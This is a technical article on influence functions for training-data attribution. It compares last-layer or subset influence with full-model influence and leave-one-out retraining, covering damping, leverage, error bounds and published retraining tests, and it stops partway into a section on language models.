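# Influence functions computed on a final layer or a subset of parameters: when they match the full model and leave-one-out retraining

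## Background: influence functions, leave-one-out retraining and the inverse Hessian

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one example had been left out of its training data. The idea comes from robust statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used it to find the data points that most affect a fitted regression. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning to trace predictions back to training data. People now use it mostly to debug models and find mislabelled data.

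Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They had flipped a fifth of the positive labels to negative to test whether influence scores would identify the flipped images as the cause of the model's mistakes. The full calculation needs a matrix of second derivatives over all 11 million parameters. This would have required too much computation, so they computed the matrix for the final layer alone and used it to approximate the result for the whole network. The flipped images tended to score higher, but this doesn't show whether the full calculation would rank the images in the same order, or whether either ranking would match the effects of deleting each image and retraining the model.

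### From retraining to a formula

Suppose a model has p parameters, written together as θ, and n training examples z₁, …, zₙ. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, and let

R(θ) = (1/n) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ)

be the average training loss. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that make R as small as possible. A query is the behaviour one wants to explain, expressed as a number f(θ). Usually f is the loss on one test example, though any differentiable quantity will do: *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the log-probability of a particular completion to a prompt.

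The leave-one-out effect of a training example z on the query is f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂), where θ̂₋z are the parameters after retraining without z. Measuring it for all n training examples takes n retrainings, which is impractical for a large model.

The influence function gets round this by treating removal as the end point of a gradual change. Lower the weight of z by a small amount ε, and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimise R(θ) − εL(z, θ). At ε = 0 this is the original model. At ε = 1/n the term for z has gone, and only the other examples remain. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

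∇R(θ̂(ε)) − ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes H · dθ̂/dε, where H = ∇²R(θ̂) is the Hessian, the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The second term leaves −∇L(z, θ̂), since its other part carries a factor of ε and drops out. Hence

dθ̂/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

A step of 1/n in this direction approximates the change in the parameters, and the chain rule turns that into a change in the query:

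f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) qᵀH⁻¹g.

Here q = ∇f(θ̂) is the query gradient and g = ∇L(z, θ̂) is the training gradient. The right-hand side is the influence function.

When the query is a loss, a positive score means that removing z would raise the loss, so z was helping. Sign conventions differ between papers. Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to adding weight to z, which introduces a minus sign and omits the 1/n. Under that convention, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, read a positive value as harmful. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, derive the score with the sign used here but drop the 1/n. This factor is the same for every example, so it does not affect rankings, but it does matter when comparing a score with the change that retraining produces.

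The derivation assumes that θ̂ is a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, so that H has an inverse. Regularised logistic regression meets both conditions, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate these conditions, because their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions and training rarely runs to convergence.

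### The score as a sum over eigenvectors

The Hessian is symmetric, so it has p perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, uₚ of length one, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₚ. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature of the training loss along uᵢ. The inverse Hessian has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1/λᵢ, and the influence function becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ·q)(uᵢ·g)/λᵢ.

Each term multiplies the slope of the query along uᵢ by the slope of the training example's loss along uᵢ, then divides by the curvature. A flat direction is an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue, and dividing by that eigenvalue makes its term large. Koh and Liang explain this through the "resistance" of the other training examples. Moving the parameters along a flat direction barely raises the loss on those examples, so removing one example can move the parameters a long way. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026)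 finds the same pattern in a closed-form expression for the leave-one-out change in the fitted parameters, where the flattest directions allow the largest changes.

An example with two parameters shows how much this matters. Suppose the Hessian's eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes, with eigenvalue 4 along the first (steep) axis and 0.04 along the second (flat) axis. The query gradient is (2, 0.3) and the training gradient is (1, −0.4). The steep term is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, and the flat term is 0.3 × (−0.4)/0.04 = −3. Dividing their sum, −2.5, by n gives the influence.

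The flat component is the smaller part of both gradients, but its term is six times the size of the steep term and has the opposite sign. The training example is therefore harmful, though it would look helpful if only the steep direction were counted. The plain dot product of the two gradients, which is equivalent to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, is 1.88 and also has the wrong sign. The table varies the gradients and keeps the Hessian fixed.

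| Query gradient | Training gradient | Steep term | Flat term | Sum (before dividing by n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.3) | (1, −0.4) | 0.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| (2, 0.3) | (1, 0.4) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| (2, 0.3) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | (1, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, one of the gradients has no component along the flat direction, so the flat term is zero and would stay zero even if the eigenvalue were much smaller. Whether a flat direction matters therefore depends on the query and the training example as well as the eigenvalue.

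Some methods save computation by keeping only the Hessian's largest eigenvalues. This is a drawback because, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, these become the smallest eigenvalues of the inverse, which have the least weight in the score.

### The Gauss–Newton matrix and damping

In a real network, some eigenvalues are zero or negative. A model with more parameters than its data can determine has directions along which the training loss does not change, and a model that stopped training early can be at a point where the loss still curves downwards in some directions. A zero eigenvalue makes a term of the sum infinite, and a negative one reverses the term's sign. Practitioners use two fixes, usually together.

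The first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. By the chain rule the Hessian splits into two parts, H = G + E. The Gauss–Newton part is

G = (1/n) Σⱼ JⱼᵀCⱼJⱼ,

where Jⱼ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example j with respect to the parameters, and Cⱼ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The remainder E contains the second derivatives of the outputs themselves. Dropping E means treating the outputs as linear in the parameters. In return, G has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, which is true of squared error and cross-entropy.

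Hong and colleagues list cases where E is negligible, such as when a model fits nearly every training example almost perfectly, but they also warn that E can contain curvature that influence scores need. Dropping E loses nothing for a final linear layer, because the outputs are exactly linear in that layer's weights, so its block of G equals its block of H. This is an advantage of last-layer calculations, but it isn't evidence about the layers they leave out.

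The second repair is damping, which adds a positive constant δ to every eigenvalue. Each term of the sum then has λᵢ + δ in the denominator, so no multiplier can exceed 1/δ. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the combination of the two repairs, G + δI (where I is the identity matrix), as standard practice.

Damping also changes what the score estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, show that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of (δ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the training objective. A damped score therefore estimates the effect of retraining with a penalty for moving away from the old parameters. The penalty has the most effect in flat directions, where little else constrains the parameters. In the two-parameter example, δ = 0.01 changes the sum from −2.5 to about −1.9. With δ =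 1, the sum becomes about +0.28, so the example changes from harmful to helpful even though the model, data and query are the same.

### Head, body and subset influence

We can divide the parameters into the head, which is the set kept in the calculation and usually the final layer, and the body, which is everything else. *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* (Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli, 2023) makes the same split but calls the two parts the "classifier" and the "featurizer". The Hessian then has a block K for the head, a block B for the body and a mixed block A, whose entries are second derivatives with respect to one head parameter and one body parameter.

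Full-model influence is the formula above, with the gradients and Hessian of all the parameters. Subset influence uses the head only:

(1/n) q₁ᵀK⁻¹g₁,

where q₁ and g₁ are the head's parts of the two gradients. Note that K⁻¹ is not the head's block of H⁻¹, except when the mixed block A is zero. Inverting first and then cutting out the head gives a different matrix from cutting out the head and then inverting. The gap is full-model influence minus subset influence, and it has an exact formula that involves A as well as the body's gradients.

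The toy example has no mixed block, so the gap is easy to see. If the steep parameter is the head, subset influence (again before dividing by n) is 0.5 against a full-model value of −2.5, so the gap is −3 and the sign is wrong. If the flat parameter is the head, subset influence is −3 and the gap is 0.5, so the sign is right and the magnitude is a fifth too large. This is the intuition behind Kounavis and colleagues' claim that a head-only score is a good approximation when the dominant eigenvalues of the inverse Hessian, and their eigenvectors, belong to the head.

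Subset influence corresponds to freezing the body, removing the example and retraining only the head. Sometimes this is the effect one wants to measure. In one of their experiments, Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of Inception v3, a large image classifier, and froze the rest. Subset and full-model influence were the same because the head was the whole trainable model. But when the head and body were trained together, removing an example would have changed the body too. For this reason, Kounavis and colleagues say that their classifier-only quantity does not measure the effect of removing a training point.

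The main reason to use only the final layer is the size of the Hessian. For p parameters, it has p² entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of p³ operations. The small digit classifier in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) had about 3,000 parameters, so its Hessian has 9 million entries and takes up about 36 megabytes at four bytes each. The largest models in the paper had up to 300 million parameters. A Hessian for 300 million parameters would have 9 × 10¹⁶ entries, fill about 360 petabytes, and take 10¹⁵ times as many operations to invert as the small one. By contrast, the final layer of the X-ray classifier has at most around a thousand parameters, and a laptop can invert its Hessian in well under a second.

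These figures overstate the difficulty a little, because full-model influence can be computed without forming the matrix. It only needs the product H⁻¹q, which iterative solvers approximate from Hessian-vector products. Each of these takes about as much compute as a gradient or more, and good accuracy often requires thousands. Another approach keeps every layer but discards the Hessian blocks between layers, which replaces one enormous inversion with many moderate ones. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* did this, with further approximations inside each layer, for language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Its calculation covered only the multilayer perceptron layers and treated attention and embeddings as fixed, so it also used a subset of parameters by the definition above.

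Researchers disagree about computing influence on only some of a model's parameters. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, use last-layer scores to find the training points most exposed to privacy attacks. They argue that this restriction avoids both the fragility and the heavy computation of full-network influence. Schioppa and colleagues, however, call restricting the parameters "prone to producing incorrect results".

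### Rank correlation and the linear datamodeling score

Much of the evidence on such disputes is reported as rank correlations. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the ordering and then correlates the positions. It is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. It ignores magnitude, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves it unchanged. A subset score that is uniformly ten times too small can still have a perfect rank correlation with full-model influence. This error in scale doesn't affect which fifty images rank as most suspect, but it matters when estimating how much the loss will change.

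*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests attribution scores against retrained models. To compute it, one trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training data, all of equal size. For each subset, one predicts the model's output on a query by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset, or of the examples left out if the scores measure the effect of removal, as they do here. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over queries. According to *TRAK*, a usable estimate requires 100 to 500 trained models. Unlike leave-one-out retraining, the LDS removes many examples at once and treats their effects as additive.

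The LDS has since become a standard metric, but randomness in training pulls its raw values towards zero, because two models trained on the same subset give different outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that, with r training runs averaged per subset, this noise multiplies the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by 1/√(1 + ν/r). Here ν is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, they estimate a median ν of 3.43, so a flawless attribution method would show a correlation of about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset, ν is only 0.19 and five runs would give 0.98. The same uncorrected score can therefore reflect different attribution quality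 on the two tasks.

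## Checking that full-model influence predicts leave-one-out retraining

Subset influence approximates full-model influence, which approximates the leave-one-out effect. A subset score that matched full-model influence exactly would have all the same errors, so the first step is to check how large those errors are. The leave-one-out effect has an exact formula for least squares but not for neural networks, so researchers have retrained networks without particular examples and compared the results with the influence predictions. The agreement has ranged from nearly perfect to none.

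### The exact answer in least squares

A least-squares model predicts a label y from an input vector x as xᵀθ, and its loss is ½(y − xᵀθ)². The Hessian is H = (1/n) Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ, which does not depend on θ. The training gradient of an example is −ex, where e = y − xᵀθ̂ is its residual. The influence estimate of the parameter change is therefore −(1/n)eH⁻¹x.

This estimate leaves something out. Removing an example also removes its own contribution to the Hessian, xxᵀ/n, but the influence function still uses the full H. Subtracting that contribution before inverting gives the exact change, by a standard identity called the Sherman–Morrison formula:

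θ̂₋z − θ̂ = −(1/n)eH⁻¹x / (1 − h), where h = (1/n)xᵀH⁻¹x.

Here h is the example's leverage, which is how much the model's prediction for the example rises when the example's label rises by one. It lies between 0 and 1. For any query that is linear in the parameters, such as a prediction, the leave-one-out effect is exactly the influence estimate divided by 1 − h.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and no intercept. Four training examples have input 1 and label 1, and a fifth has input 2 and label 6. The fitted value of θ is (4 × 1 + 2 × 6)/(4 × 1² + 2²) = 16/8 = 2. The fifth example has a residual of 6 − 4 = 2, so the influence function predicts that removing it will change θ by −(2 × 2)/8 = −0.5. But the other four examples fit θ = 1 perfectly, so the true change is −1. The prediction is half the true change because the fifth example has a leverage of 2²/8 = 0.5.

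If the query is now the loss on a test example with input 1 and label 1, removing the fifth training example lowers this loss from 0.5 to 0. The influence function predicts a fall of exactly 0.5, even though its parameter change is half the size it should be. The estimate ignores both leverage and the curvature of the query loss, and here the two errors cancel, so one matching number is weak evidence that a score works. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) notes that the omitted curvature term is never negative for a test loss, even when the influence is negative.

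Leverage is high for examples that lie along flat directions. In terms of the Hessian's eigenvectors,

h = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ·x)²/λᵢ.

In the earlier two-parameter case, the eigenvalues are 4 along the steep axis and 0.04 along the flat one. With n = 100, an example with input (2, 0) has a leverage of 0.01, while an example with input (0, 1.4) has a leverage of 0.49, even though its input is shorter. All 100 examples together contribute 100 × 0.04 = 4 to the curvature along the flat axis. The second example contributes 1.96 of that, so removing it cuts the curvature along that axis by about half.

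The full-model score is least reliable in the flat directions, which are also where leaving out parameters can distort a subset score the most.

Leverage also affects rankings, because it differs between examples. Suppose one example has an influence of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1, and another has an influence of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5. Their true effects are about 1.1 and 1.6, so the influence function puts them in the wrong order.

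The leverages of the n training examples add up to p, the number of parameters, so their average is p/n. A regression with 100 parameters and 10,000 examples has an average leverage of 0.01, and the correction is negligible for most examples. With 5,000 parameters, the average would be 0.5.

### Leverage in a trained head

A final layer that classifies frozen features into two classes is a logistic regression, and the same correction works there almost exactly. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, define the leverage of an example in logistic regression as

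h = ŷ(1 − ŷ) · (1/n)xᵀH⁻¹x,

where ŷ is the predicted probability of the positive class. Dividing the influence estimate by 1 − h gives the result of one step of Newton's method, an optimiser that jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss, using the Hessian of the remaining examples. In least squares this step is exact. In logistic regression a small error remains because the Hessian changes as the parameters move.

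Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five binary classification tasks covering images, email and audio. In four, the inputs were features from a frozen network, so the head was the whole trainable model. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, refitted the classifier and compared predicted with actual changes. Plain influence typically underestimated the changes, while the rescaled version predicted them closely.

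One task was to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 images with 2,048 features each, so the head had more parameters than there were training examples. Plain influence was accurate on this task only under strong regularisation. On film reviews with 512 features, it was accurate when there were many reviews and got worse as the researchers reduced the number. They also added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set of a truck-versus-car classifier. Plain influence underestimated how much removing the copy would change the prediction for that image, which is a drawback when using influence to find labelling errors.

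These classifiers should be the easiest case for a last-layer score because they have no earlier layers to leave out, but the score can still be wrong by a large factor when the head has about as many parameters as there are examples. Computing each example's leverage to check for this takes little extra compute, since it needs only one more matrix-vector product per example once the head's Hessian has been inverted.

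*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* derives a similar formula for a wider class of convex losses, in regularised linear models with about as many parameters as examples. This formula for the leave-one-out change uses the Hessian computed on the remaining examples, whereas the influence function uses the Hessian computed on all examples. In this setting, the effect of one example depends on all the others, even when the dataset is very large.

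### Error bounds and the smallest eigenvalue

For models without an exact formula, there are bounds on the error. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, collect several earlier analyses of convex models into one statement. It makes three assumptions about the total training loss, which is the sum over examples rather than the average:

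- After the removal, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is at least μ at every possible value of the parameters.
- The Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance moved in parameter space.
- No training gradient is longer than G.

Then, after removing k examples, the distance between the Newton-step estimate and the retrained parameters is at most a constant times

M G² k² / μ³.

Halving the smallest eigenvalue makes the bound eight times larger. The bound covers the Newton step, and the influence function has a further error because it ignores the change in the Hessian. For one example in logistic regression, this further error is h/(1 − h) times the influence estimate of the parameter change.

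The bound explains why flat directions are a problem, but it is too loose to guarantee that a score is accurate. Without regularisation, logistic regression has no positive μ that holds for every θ. Regularisation provides one, but the amounts people use in practice are tiny. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that, at the regularisation strength that gives the best predictions, the bound grows with the dataset, although the actual error shrinks.

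They replace it with a theorem that only requires the loss to curve upwards near the Newton-step estimate and the Hessian to change slowly along the direction in which the parameters move. If the loss is convex, the theorem guarantees that the retrained model is close to the estimate. Otherwise, it only guarantees that some local minimum is nearby, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one.

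They then work out typical errors for logistic regression on Gaussian inputs with d features, where d is much smaller than √n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, removing one random example gives an error of about d/n² for the Newton step and d^(3/2)/n² for the influence function. The leave-one-out change is about √d/n, so the influence function has a relative error of around d/n, which is the average leverage. For a well-behaved head with p parameters, p/n is therefore a reasonable first guess at the relative error.

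Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, prove a related bound for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. They compare the influence function with the actual effect of shifting a small amount of weight onto one example. Their bound also gets worse as the smallest eigenvalue falls, and the number of examples needed for it to hold grows in inverse proportion to that eigenvalue.

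### What training to convergence secures

Training to convergence, often given as the condition for influence functions to work, meets only some of the derivation's assumptions. The first step holds if training reaches a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero, but the Hessian may still have no inverse, and there may be more than one minimum. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, there may be no minimum at all.

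In logistic regression without regularisation, no finite θ minimises the average loss if the data are separable, meaning that some θ puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary. Scaling up this θ makes every prediction more confident and lowers every loss, so the average loss approaches zero without reaching it and training keeps increasing the weights. A neural network that classifies all its training examples correctly has the same problem, because scaling up its final layer also lowers every loss.

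The curvature disappears along with the loss. Each example contributes to the Hessian in proportion to ŷ(1 − ŷ), and Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that this factor decays exponentially as the weights grow. The table shows this for a one-parameter classifier in which every example has input 1 and a positive label. The last two columns give the size of the estimated change in θ before dividing by n, first without damping and then with a damping of 0.001.

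| θ | Average loss | Curvature | Estimated change, no damping | Estimated change, damping 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1.00 | 0.043 |

The gradient and the curvature shrink together, so their ratio settles near 1. With damping, the ratio falls toward zero once the curvature drops below the damping constant. Between θ = 5 and θ = 10, the damped score falls by a factor of 20, while the predicted probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.99995. The size of the damped score therefore depends on when training stopped.

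An L2 penalty on the weights fixes this in logistic regression by guaranteeing a finite minimum and adding a constant to every Hessian eigenvalue. Weight decay, the equivalent for neural networks, makes the problem better conditioned but can't guarantee a single minimum. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reports that the most negative Hessian eigenvalue of a ResNet image classifier was about −5, so the network was not at a minimum. Its regularisation was on the order of 0.0001, far too weak to make every eigenvalue positive. Training commonly ends away from a minimum, so practitioners usually compute the gradients and curvature at the final parameters, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains.

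Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the influence of one example on another changes as a network learns, so a network may not have one fixed influence score to estimate. They trained a small linear network to predict the features of items such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine. It learned to separate animals from plants first and mammals from birds later. The dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow in the first stage and hurt it in the second. Retraining without individual items showed the same kind of reversal. A score computed from the final parameters can therefore have the opposite sign to one from an earlier checkpoint, and both can be correct for their point in training.

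### Retraining tests on neural networks

Koh and Liang carried out the first well-known tests. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters to recognise handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, using 55,000 images and an L2 penalty of 0.01. For one test image that the model got wrong, they took the 500 training images with the largest influence on it and retrained without each one separately. The predicted and actual changes in loss were nearly equal. Leverage was not a problem because its average can't exceed 7,840/55,000, or about 0.14.

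Their second test used a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST data. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. For each of the 100 most influential images, they measured the actual change by removing the image and continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from scratch. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

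The method also failed on a convex model, a linear support vector machine. This model uses the hinge loss, which is two straight lines joined at a corner. The second derivative of the loss is zero wherever it exists, so the Hessian doesn't reflect how close an example is to the corner. Influence functions greatly overestimated the effects of removal. Computing the scores with a slightly smoothed hinge raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects to 0.95. Convexity therefore doesn't ensure accurate predictions if the second derivatives fail to describe how the loss behaves over the distance the parameters move.

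In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested a much wider range of networks. They began with small ones trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, where they could compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also dropped considerably in networks with eight layers.

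They then tested larger image classifiers. For each classifier, they took a test image, selected the 40 training images with the most influence on it, and measured the effect of removing each one. The table gives their rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
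|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The correlations are generally lower for the deeper networks. Weight decay raised the correlations for every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the correlations for VGG13 and ResNet18 were higher without it. Each value comes from one test image and 40 removals. With 40 points and no true relationship, a rank correlation would still vary by about 0.16 either side of zero, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

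Testing only the 40 most influential images also makes the method look better than it would across a whole dataset. When Basu and colleagues repeated the test on the small network with training images at the 30th percentile of influence, the correlations fell sharply. Even among the most influential images, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The drop at lower influence matters less to someone reviewing only the top fifty suspect images than to someone ranking all the data.

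On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15 for both test images. But retraining was a poor reference here. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, far more than one would expect from removing a single training image. Differences between training runs add further noise.

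### Objections to how researchers score these tests

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the tests, rather than the influence functions, may be at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size, with different starting parameters each time, and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did increase with both, as Basu and colleagues had reported. So if influence estimates get worse in larger networks, this increase may not be the reason.

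They object to rank correlation because it can give the same score to good and bad predictions. In one of their examples, the predicted and actual changes had nearly the same shape, and in another they were clearly different, but both had a rank correlation of about 0.85. The criticism is fair when the size of the effects matters, and reporting the ordinary correlation and the slope as well would address it.

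They also object to continuing from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch. After they removed an example, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. The influence function describes small movements around that minimum, so it can't predict where the network goes after leaving it.

The Iris result from Epifano and colleagues covers only the last layer. They took gradients with respect to that layer and, after removing an example, retrained it with the rest of the network frozen. The networks in their depth experiment had five units in every hidden layer, so the last layer was the same size at every depth, and it isn't surprising that depth made little difference. Basu and colleagues had computed the exact Hessian of the whole network, so the two results can both be correct. Together,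 they suggest that influence can predict changes to a small last layer even when it fails for the full network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues also found that the correlations fell sharply as the networks got larger.

### Five reasons for the disagreement

Bae and colleagues provide the most useful explanation of these results. They start from retraining without an example and change one thing at a time until they reach the influence estimate used in practice, which divides the total disagreement between the two into five parts.

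The first change is where retraining starts. An influence function describes movement away from the trained parameters, so it is closer to retraining from those parameters (a warm start) than from the original random ones (a cold start). When a network has many minima, the two starts can reach different parameters, and the difference between their results is called the warm-start gap.

Damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the old parameters, and adding this penalty to the warm start creates the proximity gap.

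The third change deals with unfinished training. If a network has not converged, training it further without an example changes it in two ways. It responds to the removal, but it also continues to learn from the rest of the data. To isolate the response to the removal, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with a measure of how far the network's outputs have moved from their current values. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It consists of the parameters θ that minimise

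(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(oⱼ(θ), oⱼ(θˢ)) − (1/n)L(z, θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here θˢ are the parameters at the end of training, oⱼ(θ) are the network's outputs on example j, and δ is the damping. Dⱼ is the Bregman divergence. If ℓⱼ(a) is the loss on example j when the network outputs a, then

Dⱼ(a, b) = ℓⱼ(a) − ℓⱼ(b) − ∇ℓⱼ(b)ᵀ(a − b).

This is the difference between the loss at a and a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from b. For the squared-error loss used above, it is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs, and the labels cancel out. For cross-entropy, minimising it is equivalent to training on the network's own earlier predictions as labels.

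The first of the PBRF's three terms keeps the outputs on the training data the same, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Without the second term, θˢ would be the exact minimum even if training had stopped early. The PBRF therefore describes how the current network would change if it were made to forget one example with as little other change as possible. The difference between this and damped warm-start retraining is the non-convergence gap.

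The computed influence still differs from the PBRF for two reasons. The influence function is a first-order estimate, which introduces linearisation error, and iterative methods for computing H⁻¹q add solver error, which better solvers can reduce. In least squares with no damping, the PBRF is identical to exact leave-one-out retraining, and the linearisation error is the factor of 1/(1 − h) from the start of this section.

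| Source of disagreement | What differs | What is left once training has converged |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Starting from random or trained parameters | All of it, unless there is only one minimum |
| Proximity gap | Retraining without or with the damping penalty | All of it, for as long as there is damping |
| Non-convergence gap | Original loss or Bregman divergence | Only the effect of E, the part of the Hessian that the Gauss–Newton matrix omits |
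| Linearisation error | PBRF or its first-order estimate | All of it, including the leverage error |
| Solver error | Exact or approximate H⁻¹q | All of it |

Training to convergence therefore removes most of one of the five terms. For regularised logistic regression, that is enough for influence to predict leave-one-out retraining, because the loss has only one minimum and little damping is needed. Bae and colleagues found that all five terms were small for logistic regression on two medical datasets.

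In neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement. The linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most cases. The networks ranged from small regression models to image classifiers and a two-layer language model. In the language model, trained for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

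They also compared influence estimates with three kinds of retraining on MNIST, removing 20 random training examples one at a time. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
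| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 points, correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction are ordinary noise, and even the −0.51 for VGG13 may not mean much. Still, the estimates clearly had a fairly strong relationship with the PBRF and almost none with retraining from scratch. Random examples are also a harder test than the most influential ones because most have tiny effects.

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 and all the image-classifier results from Basu and colleagues come from warm starts, so they don't include the warm-start gap. Basu and colleagues found that warm and cold starts gave similar correlations, but for the larger networks in the later tests, the results often differed. There is little evidence that influence functions predict the effect of leaving out an example when a large network is trained from scratch.

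In a perceptron trained on MNIST, Bae and colleagues found that longer training shrank the non-convergence gap and stronger weight decay shrank every term. Wider networks had less linearisation error, and depth had no strong effect. More damping brought the estimate closer to the PBRF by reducing the linearisation and solver errors, but it also moved the PBRF further from ordinary retraining by increasing the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error.

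### Whether the PBRF is a good enough target

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled data, and show that it can identify mislabelled examples. This is reasonable for the X-ray classifier in the background section, where the aim is to choose images for a doctor to check again. An image that the current network relies on to make a mistake is worth checking even if a network retrained without it would make the same mistake.

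A high correlation with the PBRF is not enough to support claims about what a model would have been like without certain data. For example, a hospital couldn't use it to determine whether removing one patient's scan and retraining from scratch would change a diagnosis.

If a last-layer score closely matches full-model influence in a deep network, it is likely to be a good estimate of the PBRF for the whole network, but the correlations above suggest that it often won't predict retraining. If the body was frozen during training, the trained head is in many applications a regularised logistic regression, and the main things to check are then the leverages and the strength of the regularisation.

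Researchers have begun to run this check on language models by removing whole groups of training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction, from a training corpus and trained a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on the full corpus had learned the property, they checked whether they could use influence scores to identify the removed sentences. They used GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

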